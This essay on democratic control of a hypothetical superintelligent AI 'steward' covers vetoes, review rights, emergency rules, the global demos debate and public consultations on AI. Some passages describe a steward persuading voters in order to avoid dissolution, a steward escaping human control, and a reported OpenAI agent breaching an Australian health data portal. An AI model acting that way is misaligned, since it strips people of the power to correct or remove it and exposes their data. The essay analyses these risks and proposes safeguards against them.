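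The difficulty is enforcement, because people have had much less power over the international trusts meant to serve them than beneficiaries have over a private trust. Those beneficiaries can take the trustee to court, and the court can replace her. Under an English rule that dates from *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), adult beneficiaries who are together entitled to all the property can even end the trust themselves.

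After the First World War, the League of Nations entrusted South West Africa, now Namibia, to South Africa, which had a duty to promote the inhabitants' wellbeing but imposed apartheid on them. Ethiopia and Liberia sued, but in 1966 the International Court of Justice held, on its president's casting vote, that they had no legal right to bring the claim. The inhabitants themselves couldn't sue. The General Assembly ended South Africa's mandate later that year, but South Africa stayed until Namibia became independent in 1990, so people born in the mandate's early years could have spent their whole lives under its rule.

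A steward's charter could do better by creating a court where Kenyans and Bangladeshis could bring cases directly. The court would need the power to suspend a ruling and, in an extreme case, to transfer a key from one government to another. Trusteeship could then help in both disputes. But the court would be more powerful than any key-holder, so people without keys would want a say in choosing the judges.

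### Reserved votes and shared seats

Reserved votes let outsiders speak for themselves. Kenya could propose a new grain rule and make the founders defend the old one in public, but it would lose the vote if the founders voted together. Outsiders would need a majority of the votes to pass anything against the founders' wishes, and the founders are unlikely to grant that.

A blocking share is more realistic, but it wouldn't necessarily stop a dissolution. Forethought's draft treaty lists deploying a model as a major decision but doesn't mention withdrawing one. On a literal reading, withdrawal needs only an ordinary majority, which the United States has by itself. Bangladesh would therefore need the charter to require at least as many votes to end the steward's service as to start it. Outsiders would also have to agree with one another, and a government that received enough grain under the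 old rule might well vote to keep that rule.

Small countries could also pool their votes. The International Monetary Fund has 191 member countries but only 25 executive directors. A few large shareholders, such as the United States, Japan and China, each have their own director, but most countries share one with a group of others. Bangladesh shares a director with India, Sri Lanka and Bhutan. India has more than four fifths of the group's votes, so the director is normally Indian. The director has to cast all of the group's votes the same way, even if its members disagree.

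If the steward's river policy pitted Bangladesh against India, Bangladesh could put its case to their constituency's director, but he would answer mainly to India's government. Constituency members elect a director for two years and have no formal power to dismiss him before his term ends. A Bangladeshi voter who wanted a different director would have to change her own government and hope that the new one could persuade India's.

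Constituencies of more equal members could work better. The 1964 agreement that set up Intelsat, on which Forethought's project is modelled, let countries with small stakes combine them to qualify for a seat. If Forethought's project did the same, the countries of sub-Saharan Africa could get a seat by pooling their reserved shares, which would total about 2 per cent. That seat would represent about 1.2 billion people, whereas the average founder other than the United States has almost the same share of the vote for about 52 million.

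A charter could make shared seats fairer by rotating the director's job among the member countries, letting the director split the group's votes, and allowing a majority of those countries to recall the director. States without keys would then have informed representatives at meetings, which would help them even when they were outvoted, because they would learn early what the key-holders were planning.

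### The right to trigger a review

People without a vote can sometimes force an institution to review its actions. Since 1993, groups of two or more people who believe that a World Bank project has harmed or is likely to harm them have been able to ask the Bank's Inspection Panel to investigate whether the Bank broke its own rules. The first request came from Nepal in 1994 and concerned the planned Arun III dam. The Nepali government wanted the dam, but the people who complained didn't need its permission. After an investigation, the Bank withdrew from the project in 1995.

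A similar right would be the best tool for the grain dispute. Suppose ten governments or five million adults could demand a review of any of the steward's rules. Independent investigators would get access to the steward's records and publish their findings, and the key-holders would have to vote in public on whether to keep the rule. Kenyans could then start a correction without first persuading a key-holder, which neither virtual representation nor an exemption would let them do.

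The key-holders could still read the report and keep the rule. A tougher version would suspend the rule after sixty days unless the key-holders gave reasons that a court accepted. But suspending a rule can also hurt people. Some Nepalis wanted the electricity from Arun III, and if the steward stopped releasing grain during a review, everyone who relied on it would go hungry. The charter would need a fallback, such as dividing the grain by population until the review ended.

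Reviewers must also be able to understand what the steward did. If only the key-holders employed people who could audit it, a right to review would only let other states ask the key-holders for an explanation. A share of the steward's revenue could pay for auditors who work for the states without keys.

### A collective veto

States without keys would need a veto to stop a dissolution, because a review can only delay one. They could hold that veto collectively, as the elected members of the UN Security Council do. A Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes, so it fails if seven of the ten elected members don't support it, even if all five permanent members do. A charter could similarly require a dissolution to have the consent of a majority of the states without keys, or of enough of them to represent most of their combined population.

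Bangladesh could then protect its flood defences if it found enough allies. The grain rule would stay in place, because a power to block changes doesn't help people who want a change. A veto could make their position worse if outsiders who did well under the steward used it to protect their advantage.

It is also unclear whether states without keys should be able to force others to keep a steward they fear. On the all-subjected view, the people of the founding states have a strong claim to stop being ruled by it, and Bangladesh's dependence on it doesn't obviously cancel that claim. One solution is to let the founders leave without dissolving the steward. They could end its rule over their own countries but keep enough of the machines running to maintain the flood defences elsewhere. That would fail if the founders feared the system itself.

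A veto that expires may be fairer. The states without keys could delay a dissolution for five years, during which the founders would have to fund the training of Bangladeshi engineers and the handover of the flood defences. The veto would need an exception for a steward that was escaping human control, since five years could then be far too long. The founders would have an incentive to call every dissolution an emergency, so technical experts chosen partly by the states without keys should help decide whether it was one.

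Even then, a legal veto doesn't physically prevent anyone from using a kill switch. If a founder cut the power in breach of the charter, the flood defences would fail before any lawsuit began. Bangladesh would be safer with local control systems that kept the pumps working without the steward.

### Exemption and benefit-sharing

Some countries might prefer to stay outside the steward's authority. Denmark joined later stages of European integration only after securing opt-outs from the common currency, defence and other matters. Its voters gave up the defence opt-out in a 2022 referendum. A country could similarly exempt itself from the steward's rule over laboratories, for example, and join later if it approved of the results.

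Exemption can prevent domination if the key-holders can't revoke it, but it doesn't help someone who complains that she gets too little from the steward. Kenya wouldn't get more grain by leaving the scheme that distributes it, and an exempt Bangladesh would have to maintain its own flood defences from the first day. Forethought's promise to respect outsiders' sovereignty is also weak, because enforcing the project's agreements takes a two-thirds vote. A country whose sovereignty the United States had violated would need American support to enforce the promise.

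Benefit-sharing gives people money instead of control. If the project made a $1 trillion profit in a year and paid out the 10 per cent that Forethought reserves, Tuvalu would receive about $26,000 per person and India about $6. The equal division among countries causes most of this gap. Dividing the money by population alone would give everyone about $12, which would matter a lot to the very poorest people but wouldn't feed a family through a famine.

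The payments would also stop when the steward stopped, so Bangladesh would lose its dividend and its flood defences at the same time. There may still be good reasons to share the profits, such as fairness and peace. But shareholders who can't vote depend on the goodwill of those who can, and the key-holders may have just cut the payments of the people who most need a correction.

No single channel meets all of these citizens' needs. A right to trigger reviews would help most with the grain rule, and a temporary veto would help most with the dissolution. Neither would help someone whose own government ignored her, unless citizens could trigger a review directly and elect some of the delegates who used the veto. The founders might accept this arrangement more readily than a large transfer of votes, because they would still make most of the decisions.

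### Who is in the room now

Governments already disagree about who should take part in decisions on advanced AI, although nobody has built a steward. The narrowest forum includes only the United States and China, which held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. After a summit later that month, the White House announced a continuing "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

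Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The agreement would matter to people everywhere, but outsiders would find it hard to hold either leader to it. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it.

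Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the two countries to notify each other of incidents but not to discuss comprehensive governance. The article also mentions Australia's statement that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government's health data portals. A US-China channel gives Australia no right to hear about the next incident, even though its citizens' records may be at risk.

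A White House accord signed on 29 September is narrower in a different way. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), reports that President Trump and leading American technology companies made a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. No foreign government is a party to it.

The United Nations includes nearly every state but has much less power over AI. *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (Davison, 2026) reports that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in July 2026 with governments, companies, academics and civil society groups. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI studies the evidence and published a brief on the loss of human control before September's General Assembly debate, according to ITWeb's *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI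 debate*. Neither body can order a company or a government to change a model.

In that debate, 128 delegations raised AI, whereas five had done so four years earlier, according to a count by Bangladesh's foreign minister in The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). The foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo told the Security Council that developing countries should not merely receive standards they had not adequately helped to shape. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Pakistan supported slowing frontier AI but warned that this "must not become a new form of gatekeeping", and that Turkey called for a UN convention. India urged countries of the Global South to make sure others didn't neglect their concerns, according to Outlook India's *‘Need Greater Inclusion’*.

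In most of these requests, governments ask for a role in making the rules and a share of the benefits. Some of these governments don't let their citizens vote freely, so the requests are weak evidence of what those citizens want. But they suggest that Forethought's offer of profits and assurances wouldn't satisfy many of the governments it would leave without keys.

The two leading powers responded differently. When asked whether its dialogue with Washington was a sufficient framework for global governance, China said the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In his General Assembly speech, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). His position supports Forethought's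 view that Washington would refuse a world body with real authority. China gives up little by favoring the UN as long as the UN has no such authority.

Some governments want an arrangement between a two-power hotline and a world regulator. Outlook India describes a call for control of frontier models, led by Finland and Norway, and says its supporters are exploring an international institution for standards and verification. At the General Assembly, French President Emmanuel Macron urged countries to build their own capacity to audit AI models so they wouldn't depend on a few private companies. A country without a key would need that capacity to show that a steward's grain rule was unfair.

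## Whether everyone's say must be a vote, and whether the world could hold one

Even if an audit proved the steward's grain rule unfair, someone would still need the power to change it. Under both democratic principles, people are entitled to a "say", which could mean anything from a chance to complain to the power to decide alone.

### From a hearing to a veto

Suppose the steward closes a fishery off Senegal for ten years so that the stock can recover, and a woman who smokes and sells fish there loses her living. Her standing might entitle her to:

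- a hearing, in which someone with power over the closure has to listen to her before it begins;
- a reasoned answer, which has to deal with what she said;
- a right to challenge the closure before an independent body that can cancel it;
- an equal vote on the steward's powers over fisheries, or on whether it should go on governing;
- a veto, with which she could stop the closure by herself.

These usually get stronger in that order. But one vote among eight billion will almost never change a result, while a successful challenge would reopen the fishery, so she might sensibly prefer the challenge. Still, a challenge only tests the closure against existing rules, while a vote gives her a part in choosing those rules.

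The all-subjected principle most strongly supports an equal vote. If a person's complaint is that others rule her and she doesn't rule them in return, a hearing won't answer it, because a kind master can listen to his slave and still be his master. Pettit also treats the right to challenge decisions as central, since an elected majority can dominate people too. The principle doesn't support giving everyone a veto, because one person could then keep everyone else under the steward's rule by blocking its dissolution.

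The all-affected principle supports different entitlements for different people. In *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy?*, the political theorist Valentini sets out a version that covers only important interests. She doesn't think she is entitled to a vote if her town council closes a street and adds a few hundred metres to her walk. Losing a livelihood is much more serious, so the fish seller would have a vote, which would count for more if votes were weighted by stakes. Gould's basic-rights test could identify the groups with the best claim to a veto.

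On the state-based view, the fish seller votes in Senegal and her government votes abroad, although she could still have a personal right to be heard or to bring a challenge. An instrumentalist would favour whatever improves the steward's decisions. Hearings do well on that test because the fish seller may know things about the catch that the steward's sensors miss. Votes would be justified only if they improved decisions too, and vetoes usually do badly because they can block good corrections as well as bad ones.

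All four views can therefore support hearings and reasoned answers, at least for people with a serious complaint. That makes hearings and answers easy to agree on, but also easy to offer in place of something stronger. With very little effort, a superintelligence could send eight billion people courteous, personal and well-argued replies without changing anything.

### Leaving the steward alone is a decision too

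A government that uses a veto over correction to keep the steward affects everyone who would otherwise have stopped living under it. The government might claim that it was only preventing a rash change and imposing nothing on anyone, but Valentini's discussion of taxes shows what is wrong with this. If a parliament considers a new tax system and keeps the old one, nobody's bill changes, but the decision affects everyone who would have fared differently under the new system.

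Suppose dissolving the steward requires two thirds of the vote and 60 per cent of people support it. The steward stays, so the other 40 per cent have decided how everyone will be governed. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that simple majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions. *Can there be a global demos?* (List and Koenig-Archibugi 2009) summarises them. The rule must work whatever people prefer, give each person equal weight, treat the two options alike, and respond to changes of mind, so that one person switching sides breaks a tie. A two-thirds rule doesn't treat the options alike, because it favours keeping the steward. A veto for one government also fails to give people equal weight.

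May's theorem doesn't show that a charter has to treat the options alike. People often want extra protection against steps they can't undo, and dissolving the steward may be one of them. But this is a reason to protect the option that is easier to reverse, whether or not it is the status quo. A charter that followed this reasoning would let a bare majority suspend the steward, since a month's suspension is fairly easy to reverse. It would require a larger majority to dissolve the steward or to expand its mandate, since a step like giving it control of the world's schools might be hard to undo.

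Keeping the steward can also become irreversible, as people forget how to do its work. A two-thirds rule for dissolving it might be prudent in the first year, but by the fiftieth the rule might favor keeping the steward even though that has become harder to undo than dissolving it.

### Voting on the rules for an emergency

Nobody can organise a world vote while a reservoir is draining. But people could vote beforehand on who may stop the steward in an emergency, what evidence would justify it, how long the stoppage may last and who reviews it afterwards.

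South Africa's constitution treats states of emergency this way. A declaration lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for no more than three months at a time. The first extension needs a simple majority, and each later one needs 60 per cent. The government can therefore act quickly but needs broader support to keep its emergency powers for long. A steward's charter could let a duty engineer stop the machines for three days and an elected assembly extend this to thirty. Any longer suspension would go to a wider vote. The fish seller would then have had a say in how people handle emergencies without having to vote during one.

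The same charter could put some corrections beyond any vote. Valentini thinks democratic decisions must not override the basic demands of equal respect, so no majority can legitimately approve slavery. By her reasoning, no number of votes should allow the key-holders to turn the steward against a minority.

Rules made in advance can't remove all discretion, because someone still has to judge whether the emergency is real. Their approval also becomes outdated. If the world had approved a charter thirty years ago, about half the people alive today would have had no say in it because they hadn't been born. Thomas Jefferson suggested in 1789 that every constitution should expire after 19 years for much the same reason. A steward's charter would need a new vote from time to time, so the world would have to be able to hold one.

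### Is there a world demos?

Robert Dahl doubted that the world could hold such a vote. In *Can international organizations be democratic?* (1999), he concluded that an international organisation "is not and probably cannot be a democracy". Citizens of democratic countries already find it hard to control their own governments' foreign policy, and he expected them to have even less control over a distant international body. He also thought people need some common identity before they will accept losses for the sake of others.

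Later sceptics shortened the objection to a slogan, "no global demos, no global democracy". People around the world don't trust one another enough, they don't follow the same news, and fewer than one in five speak English, the most widely spoken language. The losers of a world vote might therefore not accept the result.

Valentini replies that the slogan conflates two meanings of "demos". One is the set of people who *ought* to decide together. She argues that, under either democratic principle, a global demos of this kind already exists for matters such as climate change and border control. The other is a group that is *able* to decide together, and here she largely agrees with the sceptics. She imagines a democratic world climate body voting that the United States must take in millions of refugees from Bangladesh and the Maldives, which the United States would almost certainly refuse to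 do. She concludes that global democracy is infeasible now, but nobody has shown it to be impossible.

Her reasons for hope are mostly examples of democracy working among strangers. Citizens of large countries can't feel much solidarity with all their compatriots, yet their democracies function. India and Canada hold together despite deep differences of language and culture. Members of the European Parliament have long tended to vote with their party rather than their country, so world parties might form too, which would spare voters from having to learn about every issue. But all these cases involve much smaller populations than the world's, and European integration was built on decades of treaties.

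A steward could enforce a decision about refugees that the United States would otherwise ignore, but it couldn't make Americans regard the decision as fair. If people voted to dissolve the steward, they would have to rely on the key-holders to carry out the result.

A steward might also help to create the missing demos. Valentini considers an argument, inspired by Thomas Nagel, that a people becomes able to govern itself only by struggling together against a despotic power. A global demos would then first require a global despot, and a global demos does not seem worth that. She answers that shared dangers have also united communities under a common government, without a despot. Her answer matters even more for an AI steward, because people who waited for a bad steward to unite them might be unable to remove it afterward.

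### Keep, limit or dissolve

List and Koenig-Archibugi offer a more exact test, under which a group of people is a demos if it could be organised democratically to act as an agent with coherent aims it can pursue. The test can apply to one issue at a time, so humanity might be able to act together to correct the steward even if it could never run a common school system.

A group can fail this test even when every member knows exactly what she wants. Suppose the options are to keep the steward as it is, limit its mandate or dissolve it, and the world divides into three equal camps:

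- the first prefers keeping it to limiting it, and limiting it to dissolving it;
- the second prefers limiting to dissolving, and dissolving to keeping;
- the third prefers dissolving to keeping, and keeping to limiting, because it thinks a weakened steward would still rule people but no longer protect them.

Two thirds of people then prefer keeping the steward to limiting it, two thirds prefer limiting it to dissolving it, and two thirds prefer dissolving it to keeping it. Whichever option is chosen, a large majority would prefer another. If people vote on two options and then on the winner against the third, the order decides the result. Dissolving wins if the first vote is between keeping and limiting, and keeping wins if the first vote is between limiting and dissolving. Whoever sets the order could choose the outcome, so the steward certainly shouldn't set it.

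The third camp's ranking causes the trouble. If that camp ranked limiting above keeping, everyone's preferences would fit on a single scale, from more power for the steward to less, and limiting would beat both alternatives. People could still disagree about the answer as long as they agreed on what kind of question it was. List and Koenig-Archibugi call this shared understanding of the question meta-agreement and think discussion can produce it.

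Their example is the International Criminal Court. In the early 1990s some governments wanted a strong, independent court, some wanted one under the Security Council's control, and others wanted a weak court or none. List and Koenig-Archibugi infer that these preferences may have formed a cycle like the one above. Campaign groups gave small delegations legal advice and free translations during years of talks, and in 1998 governments approved a strong court by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions.

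This is encouraging, but the participants were governments, which List and Koenig-Archibugi admit are a very imperfect stand-in for their citizens. The United States and China, which voted against the court, and India, which abstained, together had more than two fifths of the world's people. These countries could also stay out of the court, an option nobody would have with a decision about a worldwide steward.

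### One election and three consultations

Surveys suggest that many people would accept a world vote in principle. For *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (2024), Farsan Ghassim and Markus Pauli gave people in 17 countries different descriptions of a world government and asked whether they supported it. In nearly every country, most people favoured one that was democratic and confined to global problems, though the United States was an exception. However, people give up nothing by approving of an idea in a survey, so their answers are weak evidence of whether they would accept losing a vote on it.

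Nobody has held an election open to everyone in the world. The closest attempts differ in whom they reached and what participants could decide.

| Exercise | Participants | How they joined | What they could decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICANN election, 2000 | 34,035 voters | Signed up online | Five seats on a board |
| Global Assembly, 2021 | 100 members | Lottery | Nothing binding |
| Meta's forum, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Recruited by the organisers | Nothing binding |
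| Anthropic's interviews, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 people in 159 countries | Claude users who took part | Nothing binding |

ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, let internet users elect one director from each of five world regions. About 158,000 people registered, but they had to activate their membership with a code sent by post. ICANN's *Final Total of Activated At Large Members* (2000) counts 76,183 who did, or roughly one in 5,000 of the world's internet users. About 45 per cent of them voted. The Carter Center's *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections* describes an overloaded server that kept an unknown number of people from registering, and two breakdowns during the voting. HPCwire (2000) reports that ICANN, citing privacy, wouldn't give candidates the voters' names.

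Voters in the election were spread very unevenly across regions. Africa had 315 activated members and Asia and the Pacific had 38,246, yet each region chose one director, so an African member's vote carried about 121 times the weight of an Asia-Pacific member's. The Carter Center still thought the election gave the board greater legitimacy, and the winners took their seats without controversy.

The voters did have some influence. According to InternetNews' *ICANN Names Names*, the North American winner, Karl Auerbach, had campaigned against ICANN's management and accused it of colluding with special interests. But Auerbach later had to sue ICANN to inspect its records, and in 2002 the organisation replaced the elected seats with seats filled by a nominating committee. The users could not stop it from taking away their vote. A charter that gave people a vote on the steward but let the key-holders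 amend the charter would have the same weakness.

The Global Assembly of 2021 did much better on representation. Its organisers chose 100 points on the map by lottery, with crowded places more likely to be picked. Local groups near each point found candidates, and a second lottery chose 100 people who roughly matched the world by age, sex and education. They came from 49 countries and spent 68 hours discussing the climate crisis online, with local hosts interpreting. They presented a declaration at that year's UN climate conference, but no government had promised to follow it. The assembly showed that a farmer with no English and a poor internet connection can take part in a world discussion if someone helps her. It didn't test whether the rest of the world would accept decisions made for them by 100 people.

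Meta, Anthropic and other AI companies have since consulted far more people. Landemore describes several of these consultations in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. In 2022 Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, with the Behavioural Insights Team, brought nearly 6,500 people into small online groups to discuss harassment in Meta's virtual reality products. Meta held two more forums on generative AI in 2023 and 2024, each with over 1,000 participants. These forums show that discussion across many countries is possible at a larger scale, but Meta chose the topics and kept the power to decide.

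Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users, in 70 languages and a single week, how they used AI and what they hoped for from it. The speed is impressive, but the interviews left out everyone who doesn't use Claude. If Claude's users like AI much more than other people do, interviewing ten times as many of them would not correct that bias. Landemore also points out that Anthropic wrote Claude's January 2026 constitution with a small internal team and some outside experts, without input from the model's tens of millions of users.

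An earlier experiment had more effect on a model. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project collected principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. In some areas its answers were less biased than those of a model trained on Anthropic's own principles. So public input can shape an AI system, but in each of these cases a company decided whether to use it.

### Landemore's three tiers

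Landemore, a political theorist who works on citizens' assemblies, proposes using these methods to write a global constitution for AI. Her plan, published in August 2026, has three tiers that run at different speeds.

In the first tier, AI companies would use their own chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI, what it should never do and who should govern it. Within months, several models would turn the answers into an interim draft, broken down by region so that disagreements stayed visible. In the second tier, people would discuss the draft online, with AI facilitators, and could correct or replace parts of it. Gardels compares this tier to Engaged California, a state-run platform on which Californians have been discussing AI's effect on work, in *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*. In the third tier, local and national citizens' assemblies,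 with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

She prefers the slower tiers but fears there may be no time for them, so the plan would always produce some result, even if it stopped at the first draft.

Landemore acknowledges several limits. The people who answered would probably not be representative. ChatGPT and Meta AI each have about a billion monthly users and Gemini has more than 900 million, so even if nobody used more than one, together they would reach little over a third of humanity. She cites an *Economist* investigation that compared 25 leading models with a survey of values in 88 countries and found that the models' answers were often more extreme than the average respondent's. The public couldn't easily see how a model had turned millions of answers into a draft. Using several models might leave a record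 of their disagreements, but a few companies would still control them all.

She answers the charge of exclusion by pointing out that most early democratic constitutions left out women, and that later generations corrected this without throwing the constitutions away. But American women waited from 1787 until 1920 for a constitutional right to vote. People left out of a steward's first charter might find it much harder to get in, because they would have little to bargain with.

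The finished constitution would not be enforceable. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners invoke even though no court can enforce it. On the ladder, her plan gives people a hearing and perhaps a reasoned answer. It could supply the text of a steward's charter, and the referendums in its third tier could approve one. But it would not give anyone a key unless the key-holders agreed to be bound by it.

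### Voters who learn about the steward from the steward

An ordinary government can influence voters, but voters can also hear from the opposition, journalists and friends who know the subject. After some decades under an AI steward, most people might get their news, advice and explanations of public affairs from the system they were voting on.

AI systems are already very persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points more than the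 neutral chat did, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of humans.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI by 21.3 pence, so the effect extends to what people do as well as what they say they think.

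A steward would need far less influence than that to survive a close vote. If 55 per cent of people wanted to dissolve it and the steward changed the minds of one in ten of them, support for dissolving it would fall to 49.5 per cent.

The experiments also give some reasons to be cautious about this comparison. The participants were paid volunteers who agreed to talk, and many people would presumably care more about the steward than about the policies in the study. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But a steward could talk to people every day, including the day before the vote, and nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

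False claims are a particular danger. Participants were hardly more likely to feel lied to when more of a person's claims were inaccurate, and they found inaccurate claims about as persuasive as accurate ones. Telling voters to be sceptical would therefore do little, and claims would have to be checked before they reached voters.

One possible safeguard is to slow the steward down. AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver, about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Such a limit might work for present models but is less promising for a superintelligence, which might find the one sentence most likely to change a particular voter's mind.

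A ban on private conversations about the vote would deal with that more directly, because the steward could no longer make a different argument to each person. The fading effect is also a reason for several months of silence before the vote. People would have to organise the vote without the steward, using paper ballots counted by hand, and on a fixed date so that the steward couldn't choose a moment that suited it. They would also need figures that it hadn't produced, such as deaths recorded by local doctors and river levels they had measured themselves.

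These rules would be hard to enforce against a system that also helps to write the newspapers. A charter could test whether the rules were working by copying the experiments. Suppose a lottery chose 10,000 volunteers who agreed to avoid the steward for a year before each vote and use human advisers instead. If support for the steward were 20 points higher in the rest of the world than in this group, chance couldn't explain the gap. The gap wouldn't prove the volunteers right, since everyone else might have learned something true from the steward, but it would be a good reason to investigate before accepting the result. The test would work less well over time, because a year away from the steward can't undo a lifetime of learning from it.

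Silencing the steward completely would also be risky, because it might be the only one able to warn voters that a dam would fail without it. It could instead submit one written statement, the same for everyone, several months before the vote. Critics would get the data behind it and equal space to reply. Many voters still couldn't judge the argument themselves, but they would all read the same one, and other people would have had time to look for mistakes in it.

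## Who may decide who decides

Any vote on the steward needs a list of the people who may take part. Drawing up that list democratically, by a vote, would require another list of who may take part in that vote.

### A vote about who may vote

The American political theorist Frederick Whelan described this difficulty in *Democratic Theory and the Boundary Problem* (1983). The argument runs roughly as follows:

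1. A group can't decide anything by voting until it knows who its members are.
2. If people disagree about who belongs to the group, they could hold a vote on membership.
3. The membership vote also needs a group of voters, and people can disagree about who belongs to that group.
4. A vote to settle the new disagreement needs yet another group, and so on without end.

So either the votes never begin or they begin with a group that no vote chose. Whelan accepted the second possibility. In a passage that Goodin quotes in Bowman's volume, Whelan traces the results of democratic decisions back to "previous and inescapably undemocratic decisions" about who was in the community.

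Different electorates can each vote to confirm their own membership. Suppose the town with the dam votes on whether to give the valley's 300 people a vote. If 2,600 townspeople are against it and 2,400 are in favour, the valley stays out. But if the valley's people also take part and all vote in favour, they get in by 2,700 to 2,600. Each electorate has approved its own membership, so neither result shows which electorate was the right one.

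Whoever builds the steward will probably write the first list of key-holders. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo warns that if AI companies managed to control superintelligent systems, those systems would be "obedient to the commands and values of a tiny handful of people". Forethought points out that the first AGI project could give power back, for example by handing the model weights to political leaders, but only if it chose to. If nine founding governments then voted unanimously to have nine key-holders, their vote would prove as little as the town's.

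Goodin finds Whelan's conclusion unsatisfactory because it casts doubt on every later decision too. If nothing could show that the founders had picked the right people, a later vote among those people couldn't show it either.

### Where the votes could begin

Abizadeh thinks a demos doesn't need a boundary before democracy can start. Drawing a boundary exercises power over the people it excludes, so he thinks they too must have had a part in accepting its justification. He concludes that the demos is in principle unbounded. Smaller electorates can still exist, but insiders can't create them on their own authority. Nine governments could rightfully hold all the keys only if everyone else had been able to take part in deciding that they should.

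This ends the regress over membership, because the starting group is set by an argument rather than a vote. But the group still has to choose a voting rule, and a similar regress can begin there, since a vote between simple majority and two thirds itself needs a rule. The group also has to settle details such as the voting age. More than 250 million people are 16 or 17, enough to decide a close world vote.

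A more practical version starts with everyone and requires a reason for each exclusion. Dahl came close to this in *Democracy and Its Critics*, where he held that a demos should include all adult members of an association except transients and people shown to be mentally incapable. Somebody must judge the reasons, and somebody must appoint the judge, so the regress moves to the appointment. It does less damage there because everyone keeps their vote by default if people can't agree on a judge. If outsiders had to prove they should be included, the same deadlock would leave the founders in sole control.

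Another option is to accept an undemocratic start and judge it by its results. Song and Miller similarly defend existing states as places where equality and solidarity can grow, even though wars drew many of the borders. This approach ends the regress because the first decision no longer needs a vote. It is also convenient for founders, who could draw up a list of who gets a say that suits them and promise good results later. But equality is one of the values the results have to serve, and a permanent monopoly on the power to correct the steward would serve it badly. An undemocratic start is therefore much easier to defend if the founders can't make their own position permanent.

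Finally, the people left out could ratify the arrangement afterwards. The delegates who met in Philadelphia in 1787 had instructions to revise the Articles of Confederation, which could change only if all thirteen state legislatures agreed. Instead, they wrote a new constitution and chose the electorate for it themselves, providing that it would take effect once conventions in nine states approved it. Rhode Island, which had sent no delegates, held out until May 1790. It then ratified by 34 votes to 32, less than two weeks after the United States Senate passed a bill to cut off trade with it.

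Rhode Island's vote was valid in law but is weak evidence of free agreement. A country asked to ratify Forethought's plan could face similar pressure, because countries that broke the rules on training AI would lose all AI-related trade. Ratification also mostly moves the regress to an earlier decision, since someone must decide who ratifies and by what majority. It could still improve on a bad start if the people initially left out voted separately, and early enough to refuse without losing their flood defences. It couldn't give a say to people who had lived under the steward and died before the vote.

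### Whether humanity has to consent first

Rost reports that prominent researchers consider developing superintelligence without explicit consent from all of humanity an impermissible imposition. The two works cited for this claim strongly oppose building superintelligence now, but neither seems to offer a test of consent as strict as Rost's summary suggests.

Rost's bibliography lists an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre under a title that calls superintelligence without humanity's consent theft. The closing chapter of the essay, *Keep the Future Human*, is titled "The choice before us" and leaves room for humanity to go further "with strong safety guarantees and after a meaningful global dialogue". People may still disagree after such a dialogue, and Aguirre doesn't explain in that chapter who would then decide.

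The other is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They base their case on survival more than on consent. In *Aligned to whom?*, an online supplement to the book, they argue that the question of whose values a superintelligence should follow can wait, because building one with anything like present knowledge would kill everyone. They also worry that debating it now would make superintelligence look like a prize and encourage governments to race for it. This is a good reason to agree on a ban first, but the question will return as soon as anyone proposes to lift the ban.

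*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes another standard, from a public statement that calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". According to Rost, more than 133,000 people have signed the statement, or about one in 60,000 worldwide. The signatories can demand public buy-in, but they are far too few to give or refuse it on everyone else's behalf.

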